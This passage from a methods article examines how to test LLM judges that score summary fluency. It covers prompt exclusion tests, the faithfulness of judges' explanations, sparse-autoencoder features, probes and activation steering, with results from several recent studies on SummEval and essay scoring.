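One of the paper's authors scored 60 pairs of texts under similar instructions, and their overall preferences matched the judge's. This agreement supports the judge's general comparisons, but it doesn't show that the exclusions worked, because the pairs didn't isolate the excluded features.

A shorter prompt for the news summaries discussed earlier might read:

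> Score this summary's fluency from 1 to 5 by the share of its sentences that an adult reader of British newspapers would accept without correction. Count agreement errors, misspellings, missing words and unidiomatic phrases as faults. Do not lower the score for false statements, missing information, plain or technical vocabulary, length, lower-case letters, unusual spacing, or a correct sentence that appears twice. Give a 5 if readers would accept every sentence, a 3 if about half, and a 1 if almost none.

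To test the exclusions, the evaluator needs two versions of the prompt, with and without the third paragraph, and several versions of each summary. One version has an excluded feature, such as a repeated sentence, and another has a real fault. These scores are invented:

| Version of the summary | Without exclusions | With exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| One correct sentence repeated | 3.9 | 4.6 |
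| One agreement error | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The effect of the exclusions is the amount by which they reduce the drop in score. For an original text x, an edited text Tx, and prompts p without and p′ with the exclusions, it is

$$E = [J(x,p) - J(Tx,p)] - [J(x,p') - J(Tx,p')]$$

For the repeated sentence, the drop in score shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1, so E is 0.6. For the agreement error, the drop is 0.8 with both prompts, so E is 0. This is the desired result, because if the agreement error had also stopped lowering the score, the exclusions would have made the judge more lenient about everything.

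Like the test with edited texts, this one needs many summaries and repeated runs. If the judge ignores repeated sentences without being told to, E will be close to zero even though nothing is wrong. The evaluator can then reverse that one instruction and tell the judge to count repeated sentences as faults. Scores should fall for the summaries with a repeated sentence and stay about the same for the others. If the scores don't change, the instruction has no detectable effect.

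When a judge's scores still depend on a feature that the prompt tells it to ignore, removing the feature is often safer than rewording the prompt again. A script can restore capital letters or delete duplicate sentences before the judge sees the summary.

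## Examining the judge's explanations and internal activations

All the tests so far compare a judge's inputs with its scores. An evaluator can also ask the judge to explain its scores, which takes almost no effort. If the model is open, the evaluator can also examine its internal activations.

### Do the stated reasons affect the score?

A judge might give a summary a 3 for fluency and comment that "strong traffic" is unidiomatic. This explanation is plausible because the phrase is in the summary and is unidiomatic, but it is faithful only if it reflects how the judge arrived at the score. A judge that marked the summary down for being short could have written the same comment, because any capable model can find this fault when asked for one.

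Terentowicz, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *How (Un)faithful are Explainable LLM-based NLG Metrics?*, tested faithfulness, meaning whether a judge's score depends on the reasons it gives. Three open models listed the errors in a text, each with its location, a comment and a severity from 1 to 5, and then gave an overall score on a five-level scale. The researchers then edited the list and had the model produce the score again. The table shows the share of scores that changed on SummEval, averaged over coherence, consistency and relevance.

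| Edit to the list of errors | Nemotron 70B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity numbers raised by 2 | 28% | 68% | 51% |
| Comments reworded to sound two levels worse | 44% | 60% | 33% |
| Both | 61% | 79% | 68% |
| Two errors removed | 41% | 30% | 37% |
| A critical error added | 66% | 71% | 50% |

The judge's reasons had some influence on its scores, but many scores stayed the same after drastic edits to those reasons. One edit added a critical error that covered the whole text, had the maximum severity, and came with a comment that it completely compromised the text's quality. On a set of stories, this edit changed only 19% to 44% of the scores.

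Some of those scores may have been correctly left unchanged, because the judge could still see the text and should disregard a false claim that it is ruined. A five-level scale also hides small changes. Cases in which removing errors *lowered* the score are harder to justify. These were usually 1% to 3% of the total, but reached 18% for some combinations of model and criterion. Terentowicz and colleagues left fluency out because they assumed that faithfulness would not depend on the criterion.

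In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept the texts fixed and changed their labels. Five small LLM judges compared two paraphrases written by the same model, each labelled as the work of an LLM or an older summarisation method. Even when false labels left the verdict unchanged, the wording of the explanations changed heavily. For three judges, at most about 10% of the explanations leaned towards the label, and the highest share for any judge was 43%. The rewording is therefore better evidence that explanations are unstable than that the labels shaped them. The study reports no confidence intervals.

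An evaluator can test a judge's stated reason by fixing the fault it cites. If the judge cites "strong traffic" as a fault, changing it to "heavy traffic" should raise the score. However, *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which concerns explanations of denied requests, points out that when a request fails for several independent reasons, fixing one changes nothing. The evaluator should therefore repair the cited faults one at a time and then all together. If repairing a fault that the judge did not cite raises the score just as much, the explanation was incomplete at best.

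Another option is to calculate the score from the listed errors by a fixed rule, such as adding up penalties. The list then fully determines the score, but Terentowicz and colleagues note that the existing metric of this kind correlates less well with human ratings.

### Activations, features and probes

A model's activations are a list of numbers at each token position, which each layer updates in turn. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers at each position. The final layer's list at the prompt's last token determines how probable each digit is as the score.

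Individual numbers in the list are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of patterns called features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here h is the list of activations, b is a constant, d_i is the pattern for feature i, and f_i is how strongly that feature is active. "Sparse" means that f_i is zero for nearly every feature. One autoencoder for Gemma has 16,384 features, of which about 45 are active at the end of a typical judging prompt. Some features have an obvious meaning, such as one in another model that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

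Researchers can also train a probe to predict human fluency ratings from the activations. Li and Kim used similar probes to detect ungrammatical sentences. If the probe predicts ratings well for new texts, the activations contain information about fluency. The probe has to be simple, since a powerful one could learn to assess fluency on its own from the training examples. Even a simple probe can't show that the judge uses this information when scoring.

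### Predicting the experts' ratings from inside the judge

Haldar and colleagues applied these tools to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B as each model scored the 1,600 SummEval summaries. They recorded the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the score, and analysed layer 53, which is near the output in both models. For each criterion, the procedure had four steps:

1. Split the summaries into 1,280 for training and 320 for testing.
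2. Call a training summary good if the experts' median rating was 4 or 5, and bad if it was lower.
3. Select the features that were active unusually often on good summaries or on bad ones.
4. Train a probe to predict the experts' median from the selected features, then compare its predictions with the experts' medians on the test summaries.

The third step uses an effect size called Cohen's h:

$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p}-\arcsin\sqrt{\pi_0}\right)$$

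This h is unrelated to the activations above. π₀ is the share of all training summaries that are good (0.906 for fluency), and p is the share that are good among summaries on which the feature is active. If a feature is active on 200 summaries and 160 of them are good, p is 0.80 and h is about −0.30, so the feature is a sign of poor fluency. Haldar and colleagues kept features that passed a significance test and had an h above 0.2 or below −0.2. For fluency, 42 features qualified in Gemma and 60 in Qwen. After they shuffled the expert ratings among the summaries, only about 4 to 6 features qualified.

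The table shows agreement with the experts' median fluency rating, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Source of the prediction | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score the judge reported | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Probe on selected features | 0.558 | 0.600 |
| Probe on all the activations | 0.581 | 0.587 |
| Probe on active features that were not selected | 0.424 | 0.560 |
| Probe on 13 surface features of the summary | −0.072 | −0.072 |

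The probes predicted the experts' ratings about as well as a person did. When Haldar and colleagues compared each expert with the median of the other two, alpha was between 0.52 and 0.61. This comparison somewhat favors the probes, because a median of three ratings is easier to predict than a median of two. A probe on the raw activations did equally well, so the autoencoder was not essential. In Qwen, the features that failed the selection predicted the ratings nearly as well as those that passed, so information about fluency was not confined to a few features.

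Across the four criteria, the selected features beat the reported score in seven of eight comparisons. The gains on relevance were small relative to the uncertainty. On consistency, Gemma's reported score beat its probe, 0.639 to 0.557.

The 13 surface features included length, the share of capital letters, punctuation, spaces before punctuation marks and repeated word pairs. A probe that used only these features gave every test summary the same fluency rating, so they cannot explain the success of the other probes, at least in the simple combination that Haldar and colleagues fitted. But because most expert ratings were 5, a feature would need a strong relationship with fluency to change any prediction, and the probe could miss weaker ones. The probe also predicts the *experts'* ratings, so a difference regression is needed to test whether surface features influenced the scores that the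 judges reported. The 13 features also leave out likelihood, which a language model's activations could easily reflect.

Haldar and colleagues also tested whether the judges represented the four criteria separately. They selected features for each criterion separately on each half of the training summaries, then measured what share of the smaller set also appeared in the larger one. This overlap averaged 86% in Gemma and 83% in Qwen when both sets were for the same criterion, compared with 62% and 40% when they were for different criteria.

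This is good evidence that the activations contain separate information about different qualities, but weaker evidence that the judges followed the criterion in the prompt, because the comparison changes the expert ratings along with the prompt. Even a model that ignored the criterion and had identical activations under all four prompts could have one feature that tracks broken sentences and another that tracks disorganised ones. Selecting with fluency ratings would find the first, and with coherence ratings the second. A cleaner test would predict the fluency ratings from activations recorded under the coherence prompt. If that worked as well as using activations from the fluency prompt, asking for fluency would not have improved the predictions.

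### Why the reported fluency scores looked so bad

The rubric's rule against formatting problems, which the experts seem not to have applied, may have caused much of the disagreement. One of the prompt's evaluation steps also told the judge to check for capitalisation issues and formatting problems. A typical summary in the set contains the sentence "the midfielder had been brought on to the england squad last week ." with two missing capitals and a stray space before the full stop. If the judges lowered their scores for such errors, the scores depended on a surface feature, but one that the prompt had made part of the criterion.

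If lower case reduces every summary's score by the same number of points, it lowers alpha without changing the order. If it reduces some scores more than others, it also makes the order worse. Haldar and colleagues call the summaries uniformly lower-case when discussing the rubric, but in an appendix they list lower-casing among the properties on which the 16 summarisation systems differ most. Counting the capitals in each system's summaries would show which description is right.

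Other results suggest that strictness was the larger problem. Gemma's score matched the experts' median on 13% of summaries and Qwen's on 25%, and most of the scores that didn't match were too low. But the judges' unrounded scores had a positive rank correlation with the experts' ratings (Kendall's tau-b of 0.251 for Gemma and 0.299 for Qwen), so the judges tended to order the summaries as the experts did, despite the negative alphas.

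These correlations are less weak than they look. With 86% of the expert ratings tied at 5, a judge that never gives tied scores can reach a tau-b of only about 0.5, even if its ordering is perfect. The judges still made some ordering errors. On consistency, where the experts also gave mostly high marks, the same judges reached 0.393 and 0.375.

Refitting the reported scores roughly shows how much each problem contributed. Haldar and colleagues used the 1,280 training summaries to learn how to convert a judge's output into the experts' scale, without using its activations. One version of the conversion could stretch or merge the judge's scores but never reverse their order. Another used the probabilities of all five digits, which contain more information than the average score calculated from them.

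| Fluency predictions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Reported score, refitted without changing the order | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Five digit probabilities, refitted | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Probe on selected features | 0.558 | 0.600 |

Refitting the five probabilities closed 82% of the gap between the reported score and the probe for Gemma, and 71% for Qwen. Most of the apparent failure therefore came from the judges and the experts using the scale differently. The remaining gaps, 0.18 for Gemma and 0.21 for Qwen, are several times larger than their estimated uncertainty. They are a better measure than the original gaps of how much more information the activations contained than the output.

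However, refitting does not help on every criterion. On the other three, the version that preserved the order lowered agreement in five of six cases, and Qwen's relevance score fell from 0.521 to 0.301.

To test the lower-case explanation directly, researchers could restore the capitals, fix the spacing and have the judges score the summaries again with the same prompt. The experts' ratings should still be usable, since the experts seem to have ignored the lower case.

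| Result of restoring capitals and spacing | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scores rise by a similar amount | The formatting rule made the judges too strict |
| Some systems' scores rise much more, and the order moves closer to the experts' | The formatting rule also distorted the ranking |
| Scores hardly change | The judges were strict for some other reason |

Restoring the capitals in one copy and the spacing in another would show which matters more. A person should check a sample, because software that restores capitals can get names wrong.

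### What the probes leave open

Unlike the judges, the probes had 1,280 examples of how these three experts rated fluency, so they could learn the experts' habits, including their tolerance of lower case. A probe that agrees with the experts therefore doesn't show that the judge reached the same assessment and failed to report it. The judge's activations may only have contained information that the probe learned to combine into that assessment.

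It is also unclear what the selected features represent. Neuronpedia, a public database, has descriptions for 35 of Gemma's 42 fluency features. Only 7 of these descriptions contain a keyword related to any of the four criteria, and some of those matches are accidental. Across all the criteria, the largest identifiable groups of descriptions concern numbers and computer code. A few mention rating scales, which makes sense at a position where the model is about to output a digit. Such features may reflect the coming score rather than the model's reasons for it. The descriptions are weak evidence either way, because a small language model wrote them from examples of general web text.

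The data split allows another shortcut, because summaries of the same article, and summaries by the same system, appear in both the training and test sets. Articles explain almost none of the variation in expert ratings, but systems explain up to 31%, so a probe could predict ratings better by recognising a system's style. Haldar and colleagues argue that such a probe would predict all four criteria about equally well, and that features chosen for one criterion would then have no advantage. But a system can be consistently fluent and incoherent, and a probe trained on fluency ratings could learn which systems tend to be fluent. Testing the probe on systems that were absent from training would show whether it relies on recognising them.

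### Changing the activations

Researchers can tell whether a judge's score depends on some part of its activations only by changing that part. In steering, they add a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and check whether the score changes. For example, they can find a pattern for grammar by subtracting the average activations for essays with damaged grammar from the average for the originals.

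*Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined the internal activations of 25 open base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, as they scored English essays by students in Taiwan. A language model damaged 26 good essays on one criterion at a time, and two trained raters identified the damaged criterion in every case. In the longer tasks, the activation patterns for different criteria were partly distinct. Yet when a model scored an essay with damaged grammar, adding the grammar pattern to its activations raised the score hardly more than adding the vocabulary pattern did. Averaged over all the criteria, the matching pattern's advantage was 0.0074 points, about 2% of its effect.

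Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria do not work as separate controls, even in the models whose scores agree best with human scores. The test is weak evidence for this because the models gave only one overall score per essay. A scorer that assessed grammar and vocabulary separately and then added the two would also gain the same amount from either pattern, whichever part of the essay was damaged. The result does show that a criterion can be visible in the activations without having a distinct effect on the overall score.

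Steering can also reproduce the effect of an irrelevant cue. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added notes to answers, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Notes of this kind lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points out of 10. They then worked out how the cue had shifted the model's activations. Adding that shift to an answer without the note lowered its score, and subtracting it from an answer with the note returned the score to near its original level. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

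Xu and colleagues caution that this gives them a way to control the bias but may not be how it normally arises. They also derived the shifts from cases where the score changed substantially, so part of each shift may simply represent a lower score. Substituting the shift for a different cue had about half the effect, which was still well above that of a random shift. The method would suit the lower-case problem. Taking the difference in activations between a lower-case summary and its capitalised copy, and subtracting it from the activations of other lower-case summaries, should raise their fluency scores.

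The work closest to fluency supports the idea that a judge can assess a text better than it reports. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied five open models on five tasks, including rating how acceptable English sentences are. They traced which internal components affected a rating from 1 to 5 and which affected a yes-or-no answer about the same text. Some components, mostly in the middle and later layers, affected both, while others affected only one. Feldhus and colleagues interpret the shared components as producing the assessment and the rest as a fragile stage that turns it into an answer.

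To test this, Feldhus and colleagues copied the shared components' activations from a prompt that produced a high rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally produce "no". On the acceptability task, the answer flipped to "yes" in every case for Qwen2.5-7B and in 92% of cases for Qwen2.5-14B, though each figure comes from 26 pairs or fewer. It never flipped for Gemma 3 27B, one of the two judges in the SummEval study. They attribute such failures to the output stage, but acknowledge that the shared components may not hold the same assessment in both formats. The evidence for the account is therefore good in some models, but much weaker for Gemma's judgments of grammar.

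A more decisive experiment on a fluency judge would combine steering with a change of criterion. The evaluator would derive an activation pattern from summaries and copies of them with broken sentences, add it to the judge's activations, and ask for fluency and factual consistency scores in separate prompts. If the judge uses the pattern as information about fluency, the fluency score should rise and the consistency score should stay about the same. If both rise equally, the pattern works as a general control on scores. If neither moves, the judge may still use the information in combination with activity elsewhere. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) examined a related method, which replaces activations instead of adding to them, and found that changing one place at a time often misses such combinations. In 171 of 185 runs, changing both places at once made the predicted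 interaction more than ten times as visible.
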